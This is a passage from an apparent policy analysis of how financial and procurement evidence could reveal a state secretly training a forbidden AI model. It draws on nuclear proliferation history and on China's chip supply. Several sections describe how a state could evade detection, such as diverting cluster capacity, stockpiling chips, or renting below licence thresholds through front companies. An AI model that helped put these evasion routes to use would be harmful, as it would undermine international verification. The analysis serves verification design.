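The United States sent its own warning to 12 governments that month and issued about 300 more warnings over the next three years. Officials in Canada and Japan were surprised to hear what Pakistan was doing. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's export controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a good deal there. The US arms control agency later claimed that the tighter controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment work by two years. The agency was judging its own government's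 campaign, but even a shorter delay would have been worth having. The Wilson Center still describes the British action on inverters as "too little, too late".

Sources disagree about how well American intelligence understood Pakistan's progress. Bollfrass writes that British and American agencies watched Khan import goods but still underestimated that progress. The CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* holds that American intelligence understood it well and that policymakers, who had other priorities, were reluctant to act. The two accounts could both be right about different times. In September 1978 officials were playing down the risk, and by December the CIA was warning that Pakistan might obtain the main parts it still lacked for a significant enrichment plant. The CIA has an obvious interest in blaming policymakers, and Bollfrass points out that policymakers are tempted to blame bad intelligence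 when they can't solve a problem.

### Khan's sales to Libya

Khan later used the same network to sell centrifuge technology for profit. In the mid-1990s his associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, shipped two containers of used centrifuge units to Iran. Tahir told Malaysian police that Iran paid about $3 million in cash, in Emirati dirhams, which someone brought in two briefcases. A payment made this way would not have appeared in the records of a correspondent bank in New York.

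British intelligence picked up occasional clues during the 1990s that Khan was discussing such sales. By April 2000 it had linked him to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya, and by July 2002 it considered his network central to Libya's whole nuclear weapons program. More details followed, including the names of banks in several countries and of the shipping companies involved. Financial intelligence mainly helped fill in details of a network that British and American agencies had been studying for years, first by identifying its key members and then by investigating their businesses.

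Britain and the United States put off acting because they wanted to learn about Khan's other customers. In October 2003 they arranged with Germany and Italy to divert a German-registered ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port. It was carrying thousands of centrifuge components, made in a Malaysian factory and bound for Libya, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. Libya announced in December that it was giving up its weapons programs. Its officials were still deciding how much to admit when the two governments confronted them with the evidence from the ship.

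Libya is the best case for following purchases. Investigators found the supplier, worked out what the goods were for and intervened before Libya had a weapon. The seizure came three and a half years after the April 2000 assessment. Investigators could wait that long because Libya was still assembling its equipment, but Iran and North Korea had already received theirs.

### Iraq's electromagnets

Iraq's program before the 1991 Gulf War was much larger. Davis and Kay, who both served on the postwar inspection teams, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that its equipment and personnel were worth $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991, and that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Without adjusting for inflation, that value is similar to the $6.7 billion that the larger covert AI program would cost over three years, but Iraq's staff was nearly 40 times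 as large as the AI program's.

Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear program. In November 1990, American analysts thought Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated program. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission, describes their surprise after the Gulf War at how much Iraq had been doing. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. The Iraq Inquiry quotes a later British assessment that, without the war, Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993, two years earlier than the British had previously thought.

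The biggest surprise was Iraq's use of electromagnetic isotope separation. This method sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, so lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. The United States had used it in the Manhattan Project and published much of the science. Western experts considered it an unpromising way to make a bomb and did not look for it. Iraq improved the old design with modern electronics, which kept the machines running more of the time.

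The sellers, at least, could see the purchases. European foundries cast the large iron cores for the magnets. Iraq's State Electric Establishment ordered them in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi workshops finished them. The other materials, machine tools and electronics were all uncontrolled goods that any research laboratory might buy. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have alerted somebody. Other parts of the program also had foreign help. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* draws on interviews with Germans who had given the nuclear effort significant assistance.

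A Yugoslav company built the main electromagnetic plant, at Tarmiya, to Iraqi designs. The plant had a 175 MW substation and about 130 transformers of 1 MW each beside its largest building. The larger covert AI program, at 150 MW, would need a similar power supply. Before the war, no outsider seems to have worked out what Tarmiya was for. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission happened to hit the building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people rushing to remove equipment. Analysts concluded that the site was important but guessed that it made centrifuges or missiles. A defector who said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic project helped inspectors understand what they were looking at.

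Foreign firms handled the orders for Iraq's nuclear program, but no agency understood them, and action came only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war. Investigators tend to look for the purchases that the technology they expect would require. Someone who searches only for Nvidia chips could similarly miss an AI program built on Chinese ones.

Export monitoring never caught Iraq's nuclear program, but it did limit how Iraq could build it. Iraq considered gaseous diffusion, another way of enriching uranium, as late as 1987 or 1988. It rejected the method partly because it doubted it could buy the supplies without attracting attention.

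### Natanz

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, publicly revealed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The news did not come from a customs record or a bank report. By then, Iran had been building up its nuclear technology for two decades, and Khan's two containers had arrived about seven years earlier.

Procurement evidence became more useful once inspectors knew where to go. IAEA experts compared the centrifuge drawings that Iran had received through foreign middlemen with those supplied to Libya and concluded that both sets had the same origin. Iran's purchases could then be understood as part of Khan's business. The purchases alone had not led the public to Natanz, and when British intelligence was tracking equipment in 2000, it at first identified Libya, not Iran, as the likely customer.

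The announcement came early enough for diplomacy. In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to promise a full declaration and suspend its enrichment work, but Iran soon decided to resume making centrifuge parts. More than two decades later, after Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, still cited Iran as a reason to improve detection.

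### How do AI purchases differ?

Nuclear purchases are not always easier to interpret than AI purchases. Finished centrifuge components have few innocent uses, which is why the BBC China's cargo was such strong evidence. But inverters, iron castings and machine tools have many ordinary uses, and the two governments that bought them made considerable progress on their nuclear programs before anyone stopped them.

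Purchases of advanced AI chips should be easier to recognize than purchases for a nuclear program, but their purpose is harder to establish. A seller knows that an advanced AI chip is for computing, and a state without its own chip industry can't order one in rough form and finish it at home, as Iraq did with its magnets. However, while Pakistan's inverter specifications suggested centrifuges, a ministry breaking an agreement may order exactly the same chips as a company running a lawful chatbot.

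Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because, as Allison and Herzog explain, making them usually takes large, visible facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. If a state diverts uranium from a civilian plant, the plant's accounts should show a shortfall. Training doesn't use up chips, so a state could divert a data center to secret training for a month and still have every chip in its rack afterward.

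Training a model as large as Llama 3.1 would take the smaller covert program about four and a half months, with its chips running at a third of their rated speed, and the larger program about two weeks. Three and a half years passed between Britain's April 2000 assessment of Khan and the seizure of the BBC China. In that time, even the smaller program could have finished nine such runs one after another.

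That comparison is a little unfair to investigators, because a program has to build its site before it can train anything. If they notice an order for electrical transformers at the start of construction, they may have two years or more of warning. If they first notice chips arriving at a finished building, they have months, and if the state takes over an existing data center, they may get no warning.

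Late action would also achieve less against a covert AI program than against a nuclear one. Pakistan needed more equipment as it expanded its enrichment work, so export controls imposed after its first purchases could still slow it down. A trained model is a set of files that the state can copy, so cutting off the state's chip supply after training would hinder its next model but not remove the one it has.

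Governments have usually improved their methods only after a failure. Allison and Herzog describe how the discovery of Iraq's program led to broader inspection rights, and how the exposure of Khan's network prompted new ways of combining trade, shipping and network data. Intelligence agencies now use software to search trade, financial and shipping records for suspicious patterns, which might have connected Pakistan's early orders sooner. People would still have to decide how to respond to the results. Britain took three years to get from the first reported inverter inquiry to a ban. With the same delay, a covert AI program that took two years to build would already have been training for a year by the time of a ban.

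## What if the state buys at home and hides the program in ordinary AI spending?

Pakistan, Libya and the chip smugglers all needed something from abroad, but a large state with its own AI industry may need very little. It can make its own chips or use some already in the country, and it can pay for them through its own banks or take them without paying. Its companies already spend far more on AI than a covert program would cost, so one more order or one more busy data center would look normal. If all of this is true, the state could train a forbidden model without leaving a single unusual transaction for a financial investigator to find.

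China is the best country to test this on. The United States restricts its chip supply, so outsiders have studied that supply closely.

### Can China make the chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Together, they would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. The larger covert program would need 11% of that output, and the smaller one about 1%. Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. This is a serious problem for Huawei as a competitor, but its output is still enough for a state that only has to equip one secret site.

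Many of these chips still depend on foreign memory. A leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
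|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If the state wanted only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would be limited to the 240,000 in the third row. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so the larger program would need 200,000 of them, or five-sixths of the year's supply. Huawei's other customers would notice. The state could avoid this by mixing in other chips or by waiting. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, and the larger program would need a tenth of them.

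China also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that it will make its own before 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has to use older methods. The chips are slower as a result, but SMIC can still make them.

Foreign parts do leave a trail. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and investigators could ask all three companies for their sales records. But those parts went into Huawei's whole chip business, and a memory maker's invoice doesn't show which data center received the finished chips. Estimates of Huawei's total output are also too rough to reveal a missing batch. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would produce 6% as much computing power as Nvidia. That exceeds the central estimate by roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the difference is five times what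 the larger program needs.

Training on Huawei's chips has been difficult. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Chinese companies have since made progress. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a trillion-parameter model that Meituan, a food-delivery company, reported training on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If those chips are as fast as Huawei's 910C, Meituan's cluster has nearly four times the capacity of the smaller covert program.

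The state might not need new chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The larger program would need 5% of that total. Legal imports could add many more. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if the United States allowed the sale of three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

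### What outsiders learned about Horinger

Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is nearly as large as the larger covert program. Huawei designed the chips and still owns them, so it never sold the site's most expensive equipment to another company. A bank would have seen Huawei making its usual payments to manufacturers and builders. This supports the claim that a state can avoid revealing payments.

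Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied the site mainly through satellite images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings. They counted and measured the cooling units and calculated that the buildings could support 286 MW of computing equipment.

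They also worked out which buildings were running. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and in others the fans had colored "ghosts", which meant the blades were moving. Three of the four buildings were in use by August 2026.

The images could not show the chips inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it started up. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total. Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a spread of 105,000. The larger covert program would fit within that uncertainty about a single well-studied site.

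Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site's power use as 170 MW and its capital cost as $6.4 billion. The cost is about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so Epoch AI presumably applied a standard rate. The researchers worked from the cooling towers to the cost, and no financial information helped them find the site. At the same rate, a program with 100,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips would draw 210 MW and cost $7.9 billion to build, compared with the $5.5 billion estimated earlier.

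Some Chinese documents did help. Officials held a ceremony when land clearing began in October 2023, and a local government announced in September 2026 that one building had passed a completion filing. Epoch AI also used a published figure that about 76% of racks in the surrounding development zone were in use. Nobody was trying to hide any of this, but a state could withhold such notices for a secret site.

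Cottier and Bye could not establish who uses Horinger, but they write that it probably serves a "diverse" set of users. If the state trained a forbidden model in one of the buildings, the fans and cooling towers would look the same as they do now.

Building a new secret site of this size would be riskier than using an existing one. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to be as large as Horinger or slightly larger, so another would attract attention if it looked like a data center. But public searches still miss a lot. By September 2026, Epoch AI's map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 15% earlier.

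### How much lawful spending is there to hide in?

According to Epoch AI, American investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of the economy in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In an economy of about $31 trillion, that is roughly $430 billion a year.

The figures for China are weaker. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data center services company Introl, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese internet companies will invest $70 billion in data centers in 2026. The projection leaves out state bodies and other companies, so the country's total should be higher.

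| Cost of the covert program | Share of American AI investment | Share of Chinese internet companies' investment |
|---|---|---|
| Larger program, yearly average ($2.2 billion) | 0.5% | 3% |
| Larger program, if built in one year ($5.9 billion) | 1.4% | 8% |
| Smaller program, yearly average ($0.22 billion) | 0.05% | 0.3% |

An analyst could not pick out 0.5% or 3% of a total that changes this quickly. Single projects are also large enough to hide a program. Epoch AI projects that Horinger alone will grow by another $6.9 billion by early 2028. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, which would draw about five times as much power as the larger program would with similar hardware.

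This cover would last only if the agreement let companies keep building data centers to run existing models. If it didn't, the state could still avoid placing any order.

### Taking over part of a company's cluster

Suppose the state tells Huawei to lend it half of Horinger's chips to train a model the size of Llama 3.1. At a third of their rated speed, the chips would need 33 days. The state would buy nothing, and the site would use about as much power as before.

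At $2 per chip-hour, Huawei would lose about $64 million in income from those chips. That is less than 0.1% of its annual revenue of more than $100 billion, so nobody reading its accounts would see it. If the state kept the chips for a full year, the loss would be about $710 million, which an analyst following Huawei's cloud business might notice.

Depreciation is a slightly better clue. A company spreads the cost of equipment over its working life and records a share each year, whether or not customers pay for its use. If Huawei writes off Horinger over five years, half the site would add $640 million a year in depreciation with no matching income. An analyst could compare depreciation with sales at several cloud companies and look for one with too much equipment for its sales.

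There would usually be an innocent explanation. About a quarter of the racks around Horinger are empty anyway, so weak sales would not be surprising. The state could also pay the normal price through a research institute, and then the accounts would show a customer instead of a loss. The comparison works best for publicly traded companies, such as MiniMax and Z.ai, because they have to publish more than Huawei, which has no public shareholders.

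A state could also take 5% of every company's chips, enough to supply the larger program, which needs about 5% of the computing power in China. Each company could report its missing chips as broken. The chips would be scattered, which makes training slower and harder. But Introl describes a Chinese research network, switched on in December 2025, that connects 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure comes from a promotional account and may not apply to a large training run.

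The levy would involve far more people than taking over one building. Managers at every company would know it had lost capacity, and so would some of the customers they turned away. A foreign investigator would probably learn more from those people than from the accounts.

### Keeping chips from before the agreement

The HBM stockpile is an example of buying ahead of a rule. Chinese companies expected the December 2024 controls and bought enough memory for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. This gave them about two years of supply, long enough to start making HBM at home. Governments would probably negotiate an AI agreement for months or years, so a state planning to cheat would have plenty of warning.

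Using a stockpile creates no new payments, but the original sellers still have their records. Some data centers have also had to report what they hold. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes an American program that required approved foreign data centers to send BIS an inventory every six months of the controlled equipment they had received, with the dates of receipt. If a company declared 20,000 chips under such a program and an inspector later found 12,000, it would have to account for the other 8,000. The gap between Megaspeed's imports and the chips Nvidia could locate is similar evidence.

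An owner can explain missing chips by claiming to have scrapped or sold them. Either claim should produce records that investigators can check, such as a recycler's receipt or a buyer's name. A warehouse full of unused chips would also add depreciation to someone's accounts without a corresponding data center.

These checks need a reliable starting count, and outsiders don't have one for China. The estimated range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 13 times the size of the larger program. Foreign sellers also have no list of the chips Huawei made. A state could leave 100,000 H100-equivalents out of its first declaration and the total would still look plausible.

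Stockpiled chips normally lose their value quickly as better ones come out, but an agreement that slowed the whole industry would keep them useful for longer.

### Renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips could generally rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export.

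Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power China rents from US cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that the providers don't release one and apparently don't give one to the US government either. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, add that data center landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who train AI models, but Shah and Feldman consider that proposal effectively dead.

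The United States closed part of this gap on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says its new rule aims to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a license to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

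The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together. The rule also applies if a data center changes its customers after receiving the chips. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

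License applications help investigators mainly because the applicant has to tell the US government about the customer, and the state hiding the program can't alter that file. An earlier rule on selling chips to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), similarly requires the final buyer to check its remote users' identities. The seller must also list remote users from eight places, including China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, when it applies for the license.

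The November rule has gaps that matter for an AI agreement. A customer renting 760 H100s, just under the threshold, could still break the strictest proposed limit, since at a third of their rated speed those chips could perform 10^24 operations in 46 days. The larger program would need about 130 rentals of that size at unconnected data centers, which would be much harder to organize and keep secret. The rule also depends on what the seller knows, so a front company that conceals its parent could evade it. It doesn't cover customers from most of the world, and it has been in force for only about two weeks, too short to judge how well it works.

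Chinese companies can also build their own data centers abroad. Shah and Feldman report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on sites in Southeast Asia. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS reminded sellers in May 2026 that such companies need an American license for advanced chips even outside China. These sites should therefore leave license records too.

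Renting leaves the clearest trail of the three methods. A renter would pay about as much for the training run as the $64 million Huawei would lose in income, but the payment would cross a border. The provider would have an account name, payment details and a log showing thousands of chips working on one job for weeks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't know how China uses its computing power unless providers check their customers. Even without such checks, a court in the provider's country could demand these records.

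Renting also puts the secret model on someone else's property. Shah and Feldman worry that a Chinese tenant could tamper with an American company's servers in a shared building. A state training a forbidden model in such a building would face the same risk from the other tenants and the landlord.

### Which states could do this?

To hide a program this way, a state needs a large supply of chips under its own control and a large AI industry. The comparison below uses the larger program.

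| | State with its own chip industry | State that imports nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Order from a domestic company | Foreign seller, customs entry, often an export license |
| Spending across a border over three years | $0.4 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Lawful AI spending as cover | Program is a few percent of it or less | Program may be larger than all of it |
| Existing chips | Domestic owners have to obey | Owners may be foreign companies |

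The objection is strongest for China and the United States, the two states whose cheating would most worry the others in an AI agreement. Together they have more than four-fifths of the AI computing power sold since 2022. The United States isn't self-sufficient, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, but its companies own so many chips that a covert program would not need to import any.

The objection is much weaker for most importers. If a country's companies spend $1 billion a year on AI, the larger program would more than triple the national total, and even the smaller one would add 22%.

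Some importing countries could hide such a purchase more easily. Malaysia reportedly imported so many AI processors in early 2025 that another $4 billion of chips would not have stood out. But many chips in such a country belong to foreign companies that know how many they own and would complain if the government took them. The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts sales to users with American headquarters, but the exporter has to report those sales.

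A state doesn't need a chip industry to commit a small breach. Any government with a thousand H100s in a national research center could break the strictest proposed limit in about five weeks without buying, renting or importing anything.

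## When would a suspicious purchase justify an inspection, and what rules would help?

Innocent buyers also purchase most of what a covert program needs, so a suspicious purchase is a reason to ask questions but not proof. Whether it justifies an inspection depends on how much more often covert programs make such purchases than other buyers do.

### How much is a clue worth?

The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if a covert program exists than if it does not. In an example with invented numbers, an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that an industrial site hides a covert program, then learns that the site has received fast network equipment in bulk. If 60% of covert programs and 5% of innocent sites would leave this clue, the likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 5%, or 12.

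Among 1,000 sites like this one, 10 would hide a program, and 6 of those would show the clue. About 50 of the 990 innocent sites would show it too, so only 6 of the roughly 56 sites with the clue, or about 11%, would hide a program.

The same calculation is faster with odds. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying those odds by 12 gives 12 to 99, or about 11%. If the investigator then finds a second, independent clue with a ratio of 10, the odds become 120 to 99, or about 55%.

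A second clue is weaker evidence if it shares a cause with the first. Suppose the second clue is an order for a large transformer. An unannounced but lawful data center would need both the transformer and the network equipment, so anyone who has found one should expect the other. The transformer might then have a ratio of only 2, and the chance would rise to about 20% instead of 55%. American intelligence on Iraq had a similar problem before the 2003 war. According to *Case Study*, frequent short articles in the president's daily briefing seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same source.

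The starting estimate also makes a large difference.

| Starting chance | After the first clue (ratio 12) | After an independent second clue (ratio 10) | If the second clue shares a cause (ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| 1% | 11% | 55% | 20% |
| 10% | 57% | 93% | 73% |

Two governments could therefore look at the same invoices and honestly disagree, because one of them trusted the buyer more to begin with.

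The ratio is uncertain too. Investigators could check the 5% by counting how many lawful sites buy such equipment, but nobody has a sample of covert AI programs to check the 60% against. Epoch AI's estimate of the share of smuggled chips that investigators find ranges from 10 to 80%. If the 60% were equally uncertain, the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 16, and a 1% chance would rise to between 2% and 14%.

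### False alarms in a large search

Searching a whole industry is harder than judging one site. If investigators screen 10,000 firms with a test that flags 5% of innocent ones, they get about 500 false alarms. Suppose one of the firms is a front company for the program and the test has a 60% chance of flagging it. Each flagged firm would then have about a 1 in 830 chance of being the front.

A second, independent test with the same false alarm rate would cut the 500 to 25. But if it caught only half of front companies, the chance that the right firm was still on the list would fall from 60% to 30%. Investigators would do better to use the second test to decide which firms to examine first than to use it to clear the rest.

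Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA reviewed proposed sales to Iraq under UN sanctions. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) counts 9,965 contract communications in less than 11 months. Nine contained prohibited items, and another 69 contained items related to a watch list. Reviewers needed more information about 366, or roughly 40 for each one with a prohibited item. That workload is manageable, but the sellers' governments had submitted these contracts openly, and a buyer with something to hide would have avoided the system.

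### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2000, Iraq's military industry secretly asked a Baghdad trader to find 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminum alloy. Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, traced the order through a trading company in Jordan and a supplier in Australia to a factory in China. The tubes cost about $15 each, or $900,000 in total.

When the supplier asked what the tubes were for, the Jordanian company's owner said they would be made into flanges and pulleys for cars, and a letter from a Canadian firm supported this. Albright later telephoned the man who had signed the letter and found that he was the owner of the Jordanian company.

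Australian and American intelligence had found a real Iraqi purchase of tubes with false paperwork, and Jordan seized the first 2,000 or so in 2001. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for uranium centrifuges. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies endorsed a joint estimate that called them "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear weapons program. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that Iraq had not tried to revive the program since 1991. It judged that the tubes were most likely for 81-millimeter rockets.

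The analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. All the agencies agreed that they could, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how likely Iraq was to buy the tubes if it had no nuclear program. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq wanted these rockets whether or not it was enriching uranium, so the order should have barely changed the estimated chance that it had a nuclear program.

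The false letter was equally weak evidence. UN sanctions banned Iraq from importing such tubes outside the UN's own system, whatever they were for, so a buyer of rocket parts also had a reason to lie.

The price was also evidence against the joint estimate's view that paying up to $17.50 a tube showed high priority. The Department of Energy, which employs the American government's centrifuge experts, had asked an American manufacturer for a quote and got $19.27 a tube, even without Iraq's tight specifications.

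The department's experts thought the tubes were a poor fit for centrifuges and more likely meant for rockets. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* calls the department "the only consistent bright spot in this mess". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, the experts also pointed out that a centrifuge program would have needed hundreds of thousands of other specific components, and nobody had seen Iraq trying to get them.

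The absence of an expected purchase can be strong evidence against a covert program. In the invented example, suppose 90% of covert programs and 5% of innocent sites would also buy liquid cooling for servers, and a search that would have found such a purchase finds none. The likelihood ratio is 10% ÷ 95%, or about 0.1, so the chance of a covert program drops from 11% to about 1.3%.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented too. Its reasons, listed in a passage published by the Carnegie Endowment, included the very large quantity of tubes and the buyers' "atypical lack of attention to operational security". Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, when 10,000 to 14,000 could have produced material for a bomb each year. The supplier told Albright that his company had found the order on an aluminum industry website.

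The dissenters lost partly because the CIA counted a mistaken opinion as confirmation. The US Army's center for conventional weapons advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, but its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. The rocket was probably a copy of an Italian one, and in September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

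Analysts also dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not they were, so its explanation had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have counted as evidence either way.

Albright objects that about ten agencies settled the question by a vote, though most of them had no centrifuge experts. Officials then played down the dissents in public, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

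IAEA inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002, came much closer to the truth. They made 237 inspections and copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and factory purchasing offices. According to a UN summary, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on March 7, 2003, that there was no indication Iraq had tried to import the tubes for centrifuges. The tubes were a good reason to send inspectors, but not to act without relying on inspections. The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report.

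Secret purchases of AI chips could mislead investigators in the same way. Armies and intelligence agencies have lawful reasons to buy chips secretly, so investigators who trace a front company and a false invoice might find a military computing center that has never trained a forbidden model.

### How declared purchases expose undeclared ones

An agreement can make undeclared purchases more revealing by requiring lawful buyers to declare theirs. The next table is based on the same assumptions as before, that 60% of covert programs leave a purchase investigators can see and that 5% of innocent firms make the same kind of purchase, plus the assumption that the covert buyer never declares.

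| Innocent buyers who declare | Innocent firms with an undeclared purchase | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a program, starting from 1% | False alarms among 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 12 | 11% | 500 |
| Half | 2.5% | 24 | 20% | 250 |
| 95% | 0.25% | 240 | 71% | 25 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1,200 | 92% | 5 |

The declaration rule helps only a little if half of the innocent buyers ignore it. If nearly all of them comply, one undeclared purchase can be stronger evidence than two independent clues were without the rule.

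Lawful buyers must also be able to declare a purchase without being barred from making it. In Iraq, even the rocket program bypassed the UN, so secrecy did not show whether a purchase was for rockets or centrifuges. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses this by presuming approval for chip sales within and between member states.

The draft would require each government to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, listing the chips' location, type and number, and their serial numbers where available. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agreement's technical body had certified their destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips simply by saying it had scrapped them.

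Investigators could then compare the register with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors check limited samples instead of whole files. If 5% of a seller's invoices were for chips missing from the register, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 0.5% were, a sample of 60 would include one 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 600 invoices to reach 95%. A state that owned the chip maker could remove the incriminating invoices before inspectors drew the sample, so they would also have to compare sales with the factory's output, which would be monitored under the draft.

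A register would also make bank flags more useful. Most of the hardware purchases that Wasil and colleagues want banks to report would be lawful. With a register, analysts could set aside payments that matched a declared cluster and focus on the rest.

Most proposals already include part of this system. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven have a register of chip locations.

A state could keep a purchase from looking suspicious by declaring it and lying about its purpose. But the chips would then be at a known address under monitoring, where secret training would be much harder.

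### What nuclear trade rules achieved

Nuclear inspectors already compare exporting governments' reports with importing governments' declarations. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997 and many states have since adopted, governments report every three months what listed nuclear equipment they exported and where the buyer intends to use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing government to confirm the delivery. If that government has no record of a reported part, inspectors know which part to ask about and where to look for it.

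The reports are useful only if the list covers the right items. It includes inverters specially designed for centrifuges, but a buyer who can manage with ordinary industrial inverters can buy those without triggering a report. For AI, a list that covered only chips would miss specialized network switches, which are the best clue among purchases other than chips.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by creating a single lawful route for nuclear-related imports. The seller's government submitted each proposed sale to the UN Security Council, and a working group of the deal's members reviewed it. Any Iranian purchase of a listed item outside this procurement channel broke the rules, so investigators did not have to prove a nuclear purpose.

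Few sellers used the channel, especially after the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The channel closed after the UN's earlier sanctions returned in September 2025. Undeclared purchases are less suspicious when little lawful trade goes through a channel, because honest buyers bypass it too.

From 2009, a UN panel of experts investigated how North Korea evaded sanctions. It published reports naming front companies, ships and banks. The Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the panel stopped work at the end of April. Eleven countries set up a replacement that October, but it has no UN mandate.

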